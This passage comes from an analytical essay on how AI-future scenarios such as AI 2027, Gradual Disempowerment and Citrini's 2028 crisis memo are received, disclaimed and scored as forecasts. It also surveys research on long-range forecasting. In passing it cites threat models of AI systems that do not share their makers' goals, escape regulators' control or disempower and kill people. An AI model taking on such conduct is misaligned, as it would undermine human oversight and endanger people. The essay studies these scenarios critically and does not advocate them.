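Each of these stories is improbable on its own, even though the outcome they share is more likely than not. Critch's versions of the production web are similar. Because they have common causes, treating them as independent would overestimate their combined probability, but a reader who considered only his most vivid version would underestimate it.

The experiment supports the idea that detail and visible causes make a scenario seem more probable, and neither requires a climax. Laine's story has as many causal links as *AI 2027* and should benefit just as much. Abstract accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* are at a disadvantage. The experiment did not measure whether scenarios that seem more probable also get more attention.

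### How *AI 2027* found its readers

*AI 2027* attracted public attention. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast*, a newsletter article hostile to the scenario, says that the scenario's website had nearly a million visitors and that media coverage was widespread. The article gives no source for the visitor figure, and visitors may not have read the long scenario to the end.

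The climax is only one possible reason for this success, and Scott Alexander describes others in *Introducing AI 2027*. He had volunteered part-time on the project for months, partly on publicity, and he already had a large readership. He and Kokotajlo launched the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, where Alexander hoped that his "celebrity" would make people listen to Kokotajlo. The New York Times and others had covered Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI the year before.

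Alexander also names Laine among the people who published such a scenario before *AI 2027*. He considers *AI 2027* an improvement because of its greater detail and the research published with it, and does not mention its climax as an advantage. Comparing the two stories can't isolate the effect of a climax, because they also differ in their authors' fame, their research supplements and how heavily they were promoted. Any of these could explain why *AI 2027* became so much better known.

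Kokotajlo's earlier success is another complication, because his good record came first and brought readers later. Alexander opens his post by claiming that *What 2026 looks like* got almost everything right, lists a few errors, and presents *AI 2027* as the promised sequel. The earlier story has no decisive moment, but its reputation for accuracy helped promote the best-known forecast that does.

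Many of the new readers wanted to argue. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, compared the scenario to a thriller. According to Future Scouting, he counted eight conditions that the story depends on and gave each a "generous" 5% chance. Multiplied together, these give the whole story a probability of about 4 in 100 billion. The calculation is harsh because several of the conditions would become much more likely once the others had been met. If each had an 80% chance, the result would be about 17%.

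A more technical critic, who writes as titotal, examined the model behind the dates. The model allowed for each doubling of AI's abilities to take 10% less time than the one before, and titotal objected that the team had neither justified the 10% nor considered a range of values. The team offered bounties for detailed criticism, and its members later pushed their median dates back by about a year and a half. Because the forecast had attracted attention, it received a kind of checking that few forum posts do, well before there were any events to compare it with.

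### An actor, a deadline and a demand

People who want governments or companies to act have another reason to prefer stories with a climax. They have to say who should do what, and by when. *AI 2027* makes all three clear. The committee should stop using the suspect AI system, and it must decide in October 2027. A reader frightened by one ending can ask for the other. The AI Futures Project followed the scenario with a blog post called *What you can do about AI 2027*.

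The production web is much harder to campaign against because thousands of firms would have to act together and the story has no deadline. A campaigner could demand an enforceable agreement to keep people in charge, but no single company or official could grant it.

If this argument is right, writers who hope to influence policy will choose stories with a climax even when they think a gradual future is equally likely, and readers will mistake the popularity of these stories for a judgement of how likely they are. There is little evidence for this. Alexander says *AI 2027* was meant to make short timelines feel plausible, or at least to get people discussing specific reasons for disagreement. He also admits that the team kept 2027 partly because changing the date would have been annoying. Neither statement suggests that the team added a climax for effect, although people don't always know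 what draws them to a story.

People can also set deadlines for slow processes. Climate change has no decisive day, so campaigners and governments agreed on dates such as 2050 for reaching net-zero emissions. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment could demand that every large company report by 2030 how many of its major decisions AI makes. But campaigners would have to work out for themselves who should act, what to demand and by when, which is more work than taking these details from a story.

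Advocacy may even discourage scoring. If officials read *AI 2027* and tighten the rules so early that no committee ever faces the decision in the scenario, the warning will have succeeded by making the forecast wrong. Someone who publishes a scenario as a warning therefore has little reason to have it scored for accuracy.

An experiment could isolate the effect of a decisive event. Researchers would write two versions of one scenario with the same authors, length, dates and final harm, but include a decisive event in only one. They would then measure how many readers share each version, how probable readers think it is, and whether they support a particular law. Comparing famous scenarios cannot isolate this effect because they differ in many other ways.

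### A scenario that frightened investors

One recent scenario reached a very large audience even though its story has no decisive laboratory, rogue AI system or committee. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah, on 22 February 2026. The essay is written as a memo to investors from June 2028. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and describes the subject as relatively underexplored.

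In the story, AI agents become good enough in 2025 and 2026 to replace many office workers. Companies lay people off, their profits rise, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, approaches 8,000 in October 2026. The companies spend their savings on more AI. Former office workers spend less and take worse-paid service jobs, which pushes down wages there too. The drop in spending squeezes company profits, so the companies automate further. Citrini calls this loop a "human intelligence displacement spiral" and says it has "no natural brake" (Kanchwala, 2026, *AI Set To Devastate White-Collar Jobs & Spark Economic Spiral*).

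The damage then spreads to finance. Customers use AI to write their own software, so software companies that private investors bought with borrowed money cannot repay their debts. Well-paid professionals lose their salaries and struggle to pay their mortgages. Bianet's *Citrini’nin 2028 senaryosu* points out that the government raises most of its revenue from human work, so it collects less tax when more people need support. Output keeps growing on paper, but this "Ghost GDP" enriches the owners of computing power and never reaches ordinary households. According to Fortune (2026), the story ends with unemployment at 10.2% and the S&P 500 down 38% from its peak.

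On the Monday after the essay was published, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Dow fell 1.7%. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". In the essay, AI agents undermine the business of the delivery company DoorDash, whose shares fell 6.6%. This is some evidence that the essay mattered, because a general market fall would not explain why DoorDash fell so much more than the indexes.

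The sell-off had other causes. TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*, a Turkish news report, also mentions uncertainty about American trade policy. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* attributes the fall mainly to investors who had bet heavily on AI and were looking for a reason to take profits.

Investors could sell without believing the scenario. If the S&P 500 would be worth 38% less in Citrini's future, an investor who became 2.6 percentage points more confident in that future should value the index about 1% lower, since 0.38 × 0.026 is about 0.01. The word "scenario" in the preface made little difference to investors, because they had to decide what price to pay on Monday, and that required at least a rough probability.

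### Is the crash a climax?

The crash is dramatic and would count as news by Galtung and Ruge's criteria, but it is not a climax in the stricter sense. The 38% fall accumulates over about twenty months, and the market falls only 2% on the day of the memo, according to extracts in a LessWrong post also called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. No bankruptcy, layoff or political decision starts the spiral by itself.

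The outcome also remains open. Askwho Casts AI, which released an audio version, notes that the essay ends by returning to February 2026 and presenting the crisis as a risk to prepare for. Even in June 2028, governments could still tax computing power or support household incomes. The story might have reached a climax if Citrini had continued it for another five years, but as published it belongs with the accounts that lack one.

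The essay is therefore evidence against the idea that a text needs a climax to get attention. It had several advantages that *Gradual Disempowerment* lacks. Its dates were close, it named real companies, and it used numbers that investors check every day. Investors also already knew its author, who had built the most popular finance newsletter on Substack by spotting early opportunities in AI and weight-loss drugs. Laine's story also had many dates and numbers, but most of its readers had no money at stake in whether he was right about 2028.

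Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, began grading the scenario in Citrini's essay four days after it was published. Lichtenberg (2026) describes his reply in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. Citrini had described software jobs as already collapsing. Flight pointed out that advertisements for software engineers on the job site Indeed had risen by 11% in a year, and that a survey showed little change in how many people used generative AI at work every day.

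Flight also disputed the loop itself. If companies automate faster, they need more computing power, and its price will rise until some human workers are cheaper again. Higher productivity lowers prices, so people can buy more with the same income. The owners of AI companies will also spend, invest or pay tax on their profits, whereas Citrini's spiral requires almost all of that money to disappear from the economy.

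Other readers thought a slower version could survive these objections. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky brought up the "Engels' pause", a period in the late 18th and early 19th centuries when British output per person grew while wages stagnated. A modern pause could transfer income from workers to owners for decades without a crash. It would resemble the future Davidson expects, in which human shareholders keep the wealth that workers lose.

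Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, then turned the story into a question with resolution criteria. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, the markets will count the scenario as having happened if at least three of five economic conditions are met before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. The betting produced a probability, which Citrini had declined to give. Citrini's essay is the clearest example of a scenario going from publication to argument to a scorable question.

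The markets can be used to score the crash more reliably than Citrini's explanation of it. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic pushed American unemployment above 10% and the S&P 500 more than 30% below its peak, and AI had nothing to do with either. A war or an ordinary banking crisis could do the same before July 2028. To test the explanation, a scorer would also have to check whether office workers lost their jobs first and whether their employers had replaced them with AI.

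## Authors who call their scenarios illustrations

Traders and betting markets treated Citrini's essay as a forecast despite its disclaimer. Many people who write about the future of AI also say they aren't making predictions. If they mean it, they have made no forecasts for others to neglect. But an author can also disclaim prediction to avoid blame if events turn out differently.

### What authors say about their own texts

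Kokotajlo and his co-authors claim more for *AI 2027* than most scenario authors do for their work. On its website they write, "Our goal is predictive accuracy," and call the story their best guess. They also call this "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. They attempted it partly so that people could later evaluate who was right, and they planned to give out thousands in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

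The AI 2027 team also denies that it is recommending anything. One participant in *SE Gyges' response to AI 2027*, a debate on LessWrong, quotes a footnote in which the team says that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The team "emphatically" rejects this and hopes its story does not come true.

Christiano offered only "a more realistic picture" of failure than the popular one of a sudden takeover. Other authors say outright that they are not predicting. In August 2025 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technology, published two scenarios for 2035 called *AI Pathways*. When it announced them on LessWrong, it called them "not predictions or endorsements". The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published five scenarios for policymakers in 2025. In its account of how it wrote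 them, CFG describes them as "not predictive" and says they highlight plausible trajectories and important decisions.

Authors attach these disclaimers to stories with and without a decisive moment. CFG's *The future of AI* applies the same disclaimer to a future in which AI progress stalls and to one with an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo's team has changed its label between projects. Its Plan A, released in July 2026, "isn't another prediction" but a wish list, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The team seems to take the difference seriously, since it has twice graded *AI 2027* for accuracy, which it could not do with a wish list.

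### Detail and likelihood

Lifland gave the fullest explanation of how a story can be both a best guess and unlikely. He said on AXRP that an author who stays vague is more likely to be right, but a detailed story gives readers specific claims to accept or reject. The *AI 2027* team tried to make its story as plausible as possible at the level of detail it had chosen.

The team therefore believed some parts of its story much more than others. On the most important points, such as government involvement and whether the AI systems share their makers' goals, it wrote what it thought most likely. It then filled in details it knew were unlikely. A scorer could reasonably hold the team to the main points and be lenient about the details, but the story does not mark which sentences are which.

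Lifland also explained why an author can't simply choose the most likely event at every step. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month the best guess is that nothing will, so an author who always writes down the best guess will write a story in which nothing extraordinary ever happens. If the months are independent, the chance of a completely calm period of *n* months is

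0.97ⁿ

The chance that no extraordinary event happens falls below one half after 23 months and is about 16% over five years. A story without one is therefore probably wrong, even though leaving it out was the best guess in each of the sixty months. But a story that puts a particular extraordinary event in a particular month is almost certainly wrong too. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few such events, though he notes that each one gives critics something to attack.

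An account without a climax could be calm only because its author judged each month correctly but never asked how likely the whole calm sequence was. This is a more serious worry for a dated story such as Laine's than for *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues from economic and political pressures and does not construct a sequence of events. Extraordinary events also need not be climaxes, since a war or a stolen AI model could change a great deal without settling who is in control.

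The second ending of *AI 2027* is partly a disclaimer too. The team considered the ending in which the companies keep racing more likely, but Lifland said the team worried that a single ending would make it look more certain than it was. It also wanted to show what success might look like. The team tried to write a safer version, in which humanity does not depend on solving its technical problems within two or three months, but gave up because it could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. The hopeful ending is therefore the best one the team could make believable, and the authors disagree about how likely it is.

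The *AI 2027* website is most useful to a scorer where it states which parts are uncertain and by how much. For the period up to the end of 2026, Kokotajlo's team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test results. In 2027, AI systems in the story go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The team calls this pace roughly its median guess and thinks the real one could plausibly be five times slower or faster. A step that takes one year in the story could therefore take from about ten weeks to five years. If it took fifteen years, the team would have been wrong by its own standard. The team did not say how much probability it put outside that range, so there is still some room to argue about what "plausible" means.

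### Uncertainty or protection

There is good reason to believe authors who say they are not predicting. CFG's five scenarios have two endings each. If no two of the ten endings can both happen, their probabilities average at most 10%, and an author who predicted all ten would be contradicting herself.

CFG also did not choose its scenarios by how likely they were. Its researchers listed 25 factors that could affect major decisions about AI, then reduced them to nine that were reasonably independent of one another. They treated each as a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. They discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy and sorted the rest into about ten types of future.

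CFG sometimes gave relevance more weight than probability when choosing its scenarios. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It says it did so "not because it is unlikely" but because governments have more to learn from preparing for misuse. Anyone who read the scenarios as the five most likely futures would therefore overestimate the danger from such models, and CFG warns against that reading in its disclaimer.

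The less charitable reading is that a disclaimer lets authors take credit for foresight if events match the story and say it was only an illustration if they don't. Publishing several stories makes a match more likely. If ten mutually exclusive endings each have a 6% chance, there is a 60% chance that one of them comes true and looks impressive, even though its author never considered it likely.

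Authors may also make forecasts in a text that they describe as not predictive. CFG includes two judgements of probability among the main lessons of its scenarios: that "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely" and that there is no business-as-usual future. CFG may have meant only that its individual stories are not predictions, but a policymaker could not tell that from the word "predictive".

Without being dishonest, an author who calls a scenario an illustration can be both sincerely unsure and glad of the protection from being proved wrong. The wording gives some indication of which matters more. When Kokotajlo's team admits that a step could take five times longer than in its story, a reader still knows what would prove the team wrong. A general statement that none of the scenario is a prediction disclaims the author's firmest beliefs along with the invented details.

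The timing of a disclaimer also matters. The *AI 2027* team added its note about modes and medians more than seven months after publication, which could look like a retreat. Lifland's account supports the note. He recalled that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing and that the median had moved later by the time they published. But he said this after the team's forecasts had become famous, so a dated, pre-publication record of each author's probabilities would be better evidence.

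### The questions drawn from *AI Pathways*

The Foresight Institute said its two scenarios were not predictions, then helped turn them into forecasting questions. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both for the institute's Existential Hope programme. In its launch post, the institute said it wanted to widen a discussion that concentrates on a few futures, often with AGI, short timelines or centralised control. It described its two futures as often mentioned but rarely explored in detail, which is close to the complaint that people neglect futures without a decisive moment.

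In the first scenario, "Tool AI", people build powerful systems that assist them and have little ability to act independently. They gain many of the benefits others expect from AGI without building it. In the second, "d/acc" (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many communities and organisations develop technology in parallel and prioritise technologies that protect people. Neither summary includes an event that settles who is in control.

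Petrini and Erkers interviewed experts and revised the text through several rounds of comments. The launch post lists 13 contributors to each scenario. They include the economist Anton Korinek, Deger Turan of Metaculus, and Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to the post, none of them necessarily endorses the result. With 26 contributors and two authors, it would be hard to say whose probability a forecast represented.

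The experts' preferences also influenced the project. A commenter on the Foresight Institute's post quoted the scenario's claim that nearly every expert interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. The commenter was surprised because only one of 39 people in a survey on the same forum had voted to ban AI agents. A project member replied that the experts mostly saw Tool AI as a temporary arrangement that would keep the option of AGI open. This exchange was about the future people want, which may differ from the one they expect. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning positive futures with technology* likewise describes the project as an exploration of positive futures.

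Foresight then worked with Metaculus to write questions about important milestones in each scenario, and offered $5,000 to the eight people who left the best comments on them. The same project member invited the reader to post his thoughts there, because the prize was meant to draw out views like his. In a further comment, the reader objected that batteries were far too expensive to store several days of electricity, and that growing food in containers under artificial light would be inefficient.

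The prize rewarded the quality of people's comments, not the accuracy of their forecasts. This was practical, since an accuracy prize would have meant waiting years for the answers. It was also a good way to find mistakes such as an unrealistic cost, but it gave participants no direct financial reason to state the right probability.

According to the Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* website, the competition ended in November 2025, but forecasters can still answer the questions until 2030. In October 2025 the Metaculus menu listed *AI Pathways* alongside *AI 2027*, which has its own series of 16 questions on the site. Metaculus therefore treated the two similarly, although *AI 2027* aimed at accuracy and *AI Pathways* disclaimed prediction. Nobody seems to have published a grading of either Foresight scenario so far. Even once all the questions have answers, they may reveal little about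 the second half of the period, because the scenarios run until 2035.

The forecasts can already set an upper limit on the probability a reader should give a scenario. If forecasters give one essential milestone a 5% chance, anyone who trusts them should give the scenario as written at most a 5% chance, however convincing the rest of it is.

If forecasters give a milestone a 5% chance and it does not happen, they earn an excellent Brier score of 0.0025. Foresight will get no score whatever happens, because it said only that its scenarios were plausible under certain conditions. To be scored, it would have had to publish its own probability for each milestone before the questions opened.

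Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute had already used the name "AI Pathways" for a different project in 2023. They held a workshop on four scenarios set in 2030, and planned more, to help American policymakers deal with risks from AI. The two projects are easy to confuse because Metaculus took part in both, and Anthony Aguirre, who is affiliated with Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, contributed to Foresight's Tool AI scenario.

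### Whether a disclaimer prevents scoring

A disclaimer can discourage a careful scorer, as Kahn and Wiener's warning about their surprise-free projections discouraged Muehlhauser. But he still scored their list of inventions, and Flight checked Citrini's claims despite its disclaimer. In both cases, the claims had dates and scorers could check them against events.

Parts of CFG's scenarios would pass that test. In "Plateau", where progress stalls, the largest public AI models of mid-2026 were trained with well over 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, more than 100 times as many as GPT-4. Kokotajlo's team estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, so the threshold would be roughly 2 × 10²⁷. A scorer could check this if the companies disclosed their figures or outside researchers published good estimates.

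"Plateau" also has progress slowing further by late 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the *AI 2027* team's second grading, which found the world only somewhat behind a much faster story. But CFG made "Plateau" conditional on stated assumptions, including that AI companies run out of good training data. If the assumptions are false, the scenario does not apply, much as Hanson's book does not apply if brain emulations never arrive.

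CFG gives its more precise numbers in its methodology, where it defines the factors behind its scenarios. Several of them are already close to resolution criteria.

| Factor | CFG's definition | What a scorer would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | AI agents can make the whole research process at least three times as fast | A way to measure an ability that a company may have but not use |
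| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors | A way to convert differences between AI systems into time |
| International safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, adopt binding limits on AI development | Little beyond a deadline |
| Job loss | US unemployment is at least 5 percentage points higher because of AI | An estimate of unemployment without AI |
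| Quick uptake | More than a billion people use AI systems every week | A way to avoid counting the same person twice |

None of these definitions includes a date or a probability. The stories have dates but fewer numbers, so a scorer would have to combine a definition with a date from a story, for example by asking whether the safety agreement will exist by the end of 2029. The definitions also contain at least one contradiction. CFG first defines a narrow American lead over China as less than one year but later describes the same factor as a lead of at least one year, so a forecaster would need to know which version counted.

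CFG modelled its scenarios partly on climate scenarios from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. CFG notes that these combine stories about world society with modelled figures for the economy. Readers can use the figures to check a story against official statistics every year, even if nobody has said how likely the story is. CFG also drew on Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* for ideas about which factors to track, such as the supply of computing power, but CFG's methodology does not discuss how well the story had predicted events.

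A scorer could also judge a set of scenarios by whether reality fell within the range it covered. If ten endings all assumed that Chinese developers would stay behind, and a Chinese developer then took the lead, the set would have failed to prepare its readers for something important. But authors can pass this test by making the range very wide. CFG covers both stalled and explosive progress, and both concentrated and scattered control, so few futures would fall clearly outside it.

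Grading a text whose author did not want it graded shows how much a reader would have gained by relying on it, but not whether the author was a good forecaster, because the author may have believed something quite different. A policymaker who has planned for CFG's scenarios needs to know which of them have since become less likely, whether or not CFG meant them as predictions.

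## Whether slow, many-actor futures can be forecast

If nobody can predict how thousands of companies and governments will behave over several decades, people are right not to treat *Gradual Disempowerment* or Part I of *What failure looks like* as a forecast. Even if every claim in them had a date and a probability, readers would learn nothing from the numbers. Researchers have some evidence about how well people predict slow political and economic change, though almost none of it concerns AI.

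### The case for giving up

The most obvious difficulty is distance. Each step in a long account depends on earlier ones, so a forecaster looking 25 years ahead has far more to get right than one looking a year ahead. A participant in a forecasting tournament argues in *the promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* that the tournament's long-range answers read more like opinion polls than predictions. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades testing experts' forecasts and in 2015 saw no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

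Companies and governments also respond to one another. If one country taxes AI companies heavily, others may copy the tax or cut their own taxes to attract the companies. A forecaster who guesses wrong about this at the start may be wrong about everything that follows.

People also respond to forecasts. Governments and workers who believe a forecast of collapsing wages may prevent the collapse or hasten it, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect whether a storm arrives.

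Forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened. No economy has ever been able to do without human workers, so forecasters have no base rate for how often people keep their influence when their work is no longer needed.

### Forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock later tested his pessimism on forecasts he had collected in 1988 and 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and whose borders would change. Tetlock and his colleagues chose these subjects because such changes are uncommon but do happen, which gave long-range forecasters a fair chance.

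Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each participant considered a list of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, and estimated the probability that each would declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether secession, war or negotiation would change particular borders. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group were specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group were specialists in borders. The others were well-educated generalists.

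The researchers compared these people with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other predicts the period's true base rate for every question, which is an unfair advantage because nobody could have known that rate in advance. The table shows average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Subject and period | No change | True base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
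| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists did much better than the generalists over 10 and 25 years. They gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years and 9% to the rest, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. The specialists had no advantage on borders, though both groups did better than the simple rules.

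Dividing a forecaster's score by the base-rate score gives the share of the error that remains. On borders, the forecasters removed about 36% of the error at ten years but only about 12% at 25. The nuclear specialists removed about 67% at ten years and 50% at 25. Borders depend on governments, separatists, neighbours and foreign powers, whereas building a bomb depends largely on one government and on well-understood engineering. Tetlock and colleagues think the firmer science behind nuclear weapons may explain the specialists' success, though a comparison of two subjects can only suggest this. If so, accounts like Critch's would be harder to forecast, because they depend on many actors and have no such science behind them.

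The evidence is thin in other ways. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success depends on three countries. The answer scale had nothing between 0 and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The statistical tests also count the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts for one country separately, although a single explosion can settle more than one of them. This probably makes the results look more certain than they are. Sceptics can also object that the researchers picked easy questions in a calm period, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that they deliberately gave forecasters a reasonable chance of succeeding. They propose that sceptics and optimists choose the next set of questions together and state in advance which results would change their minds.

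The researchers call nuclear status and borders "slow-motion variables", meaning that they seldom change, not that they change gradually. A nuclear test happens on a particular day, and instruments can detect it. The study therefore shows that people can sometimes predict rare, clear events decades ahead, which is different from predicting a loss of influence that nobody can date.

The specialists' method may be easier to apply to slow AI futures. Tetlock and colleagues think a forecaster might match the specialists by asking whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its survival, whether alliances could reassure it and whether outside pressure could stop it. Someone forecasting gradual disempowerment would need a similarly short list and some evidence that it works.

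Forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little as the period grew longer. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any five years, and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Most people who started at 10% or more ended below the figure this formula gives. People who judge slow dangers from AI the same way will underestimate them, unless the risk falls over time.

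### Why the older record settles so little

Before Tetlock could score his 25-year forecasts, Muehlhauser looked for a larger record of predictions made at least ten years ahead, but he found it hard to learn much from them. Most were vague, gave no probabilities and came with no simple baseline for comparison. Even the most prominent forecasters seemed to have no plan to check their results, so they may have had little reason to be accurate.

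Precise forecasts could also be hard to check. A 1967 forecast said the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people only from the age of 15. A forecast about labour's share of income in 2050 could have the same problem if statisticians change how they classify income from AI.

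Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of several hundred old forecasts. It was disappointing, partly because the researchers treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1978 a forecaster predicted that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be registered as employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%. The researchers judged the forecast incorrect because the share had already reached 55% in 1985. They judged a forecast about the antennas at deep-space stations in 1985 to be 13 years off because the antennas had been there since 1972.

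The Canadian forecast was a fairly good prediction of gradual social change 12 years ahead. Scorers marked it as a failure because they were looking for the date of an event. Forecasts of slow trends may therefore be more accurate than their scores suggest, although one example cannot show how often this happens.

Muehlhauser's review, published by Open Philanthropy, gives figures from Tetlock's earlier research on expert forecasts. By Tetlock's measure, the forecasts accounted for roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes over one or two years and 13% over longer periods, usually three to five years. Some people cite this research as proof that expert forecasts become worthless after about five years, but accuracy was low to begin with and fell only a little. On these figures, anyone who makes decisions from one-year political forecasts has no strong reason to ignore five-year ones.

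### Predicting a total without predicting its parts

A forecaster may be able to predict how many companies will do something without knowing which ones will. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies has a 30% chance of handing its main investment decisions to AI by 2035, and that the companies decide independently. The share that do will probably be between 27% and 33%.

Independence matters a great deal here. Let *p* be each company's chance and *N* the number of companies. Let ρ be the correlation between any two companies' decisions, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always match. The standard deviation of the share, a measure of how far it typically falls from its average, is

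√( *p*(1 − *p*) × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*] )

| Correlation between companies | Standard deviation of the share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 14.6 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 32.4 percentage points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the total about ten times harder to predict, and adding more companies barely helps. Critch's account implies a strong correlation, because competition forces companies to copy one another. If he is right, a forecaster can be fairly confident about which direction the companies will move, but much less confident about how many will have moved by 2035, because a new law or a sudden fall in the price of AI could shift nearly all of them at once.

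Some totals are easier to forecast because much of what determines them is already in place. Muehlhauser's examples of precise forecasts include one from 1980 that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, and one from 1972 that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by then. The actual figures were about 6.1 billion and 370. He chose these forecasts for their clarity, not their accuracy. More than half of the people alive in 2000 had already been born in 1980, and carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time. Employment has some of this inertia, since many people keep a job for years, but it could take a company only weeks to let AI make more of its decisions.

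When there are no precedents, forecasters can also use economic theory, as Hanson does for brain emulations. Theory can show that cheap copies of a worker would push down wages, but it can't show that such copies will exist.

### What economists expect from AI

Researchers have begun to collect the kind of forecasts that slow accounts need. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with excellent forecasting records and the general public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The median respondent in every group expected AI to improve substantially by 2030 and the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium run and 1.7% over the long run.

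The respondents also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. In that case, they expected annual growth of around 4% and a fall in the share of adults who have or want a job, from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. According to a summary published by the Forecasting Research Institute, economists gave an exceptionally rapid scenario a 14% chance.

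Anyone can check the 55% against official statistics in 2050. The claim that AI caused half of the fall is harder to score, because it requires an estimate of how many people would have been working without AI. The growth forecast is easy to score but not very informative in the short run. Over four years, annual growth of 2.5% instead of 2.0% makes the economy about 2% larger, and an ordinary recession could hide that. By 2050 the difference between 1.7% and 4% growth would be enormous, but that is too late for people who want to know whether to worry.

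Nobody can yet score the survey's forecasts for 2030 and 2050. In 2021, Kokotajlo predicted that AI would have no effect on economic growth by 2026. That year has arrived, but he gave no number for what would count as an effect.

The researchers also found that the experts' disagreement came more from their views on what very capable AI would do to the economy than from their views on how fast AI will improve. Two experts could agree on the year in which AI overtakes people and still expect very different lives for workers afterwards. Most AI forecasts focus on the arrival date, and even a perfect forecast of that date would not resolve the larger disagreement.

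### Whether a climax is easier to predict

A future without a decisive moment might be hard to forecast, but no harder than a future with one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers who expect advanced AI to kill everyone, argued about this online with Christiano in September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had published an essay in 2018 on how quickly AI would transform the world.

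Christiano expects AI to become steadily more useful and to have a huge effect on the economy before anything more drastic happens. His essay says world output should double within some four-year period, which requires growth of about 19% a year, before it doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky mainly expects growth to stay at about 5% until an AI system suddenly kills everyone. He thinks regulation will keep AI from adding much to output until an AI can ignore the regulators, at which point everything would change at once. A company can already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and spends the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so faster design would change little.

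Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on that would happen sooner. Christiano made a rough prediction that the value of Codex, OpenAI's new system for writing code, might quickly reach a little under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he had no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or leapt ahead in two.

Four doublings from $10 million would give $160 million a year in 2025. OpenAI's total revenue was running at about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, so Christiano's guess was too low if even 1% of that came from writing code. But he could be wrong about the speed and still right that the growth would be fairly smooth. Yudkowsky's view allowed almost any result, so the outcome is little evidence for or against it.

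The two then discussed a bet on a year of 10% growth in the world economy. Yudkowsky agreed that if AI had clearly caused it, this would look like the beginning of Christiano's future. Christiano said the problem for Yudkowsky was that "you don't get to win until doom". Growth of 10% would count in Christiano's favour while both men were still alive, but years of ordinary growth would not prove Yudkowsky right, because they would also fit a world in which AI takes longer or matters less.

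Yudkowsky's expectation for the next few years is close to that of the economists in the survey. Growth near its usual rate in 2030 would fit the economists' forecasts, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI's effects will take decades, and a prediction that everyone will die in 2031. An indicator that cannot distinguish gradual disempowerment from normal technology may also fail to distinguish either from a sudden catastrophe.

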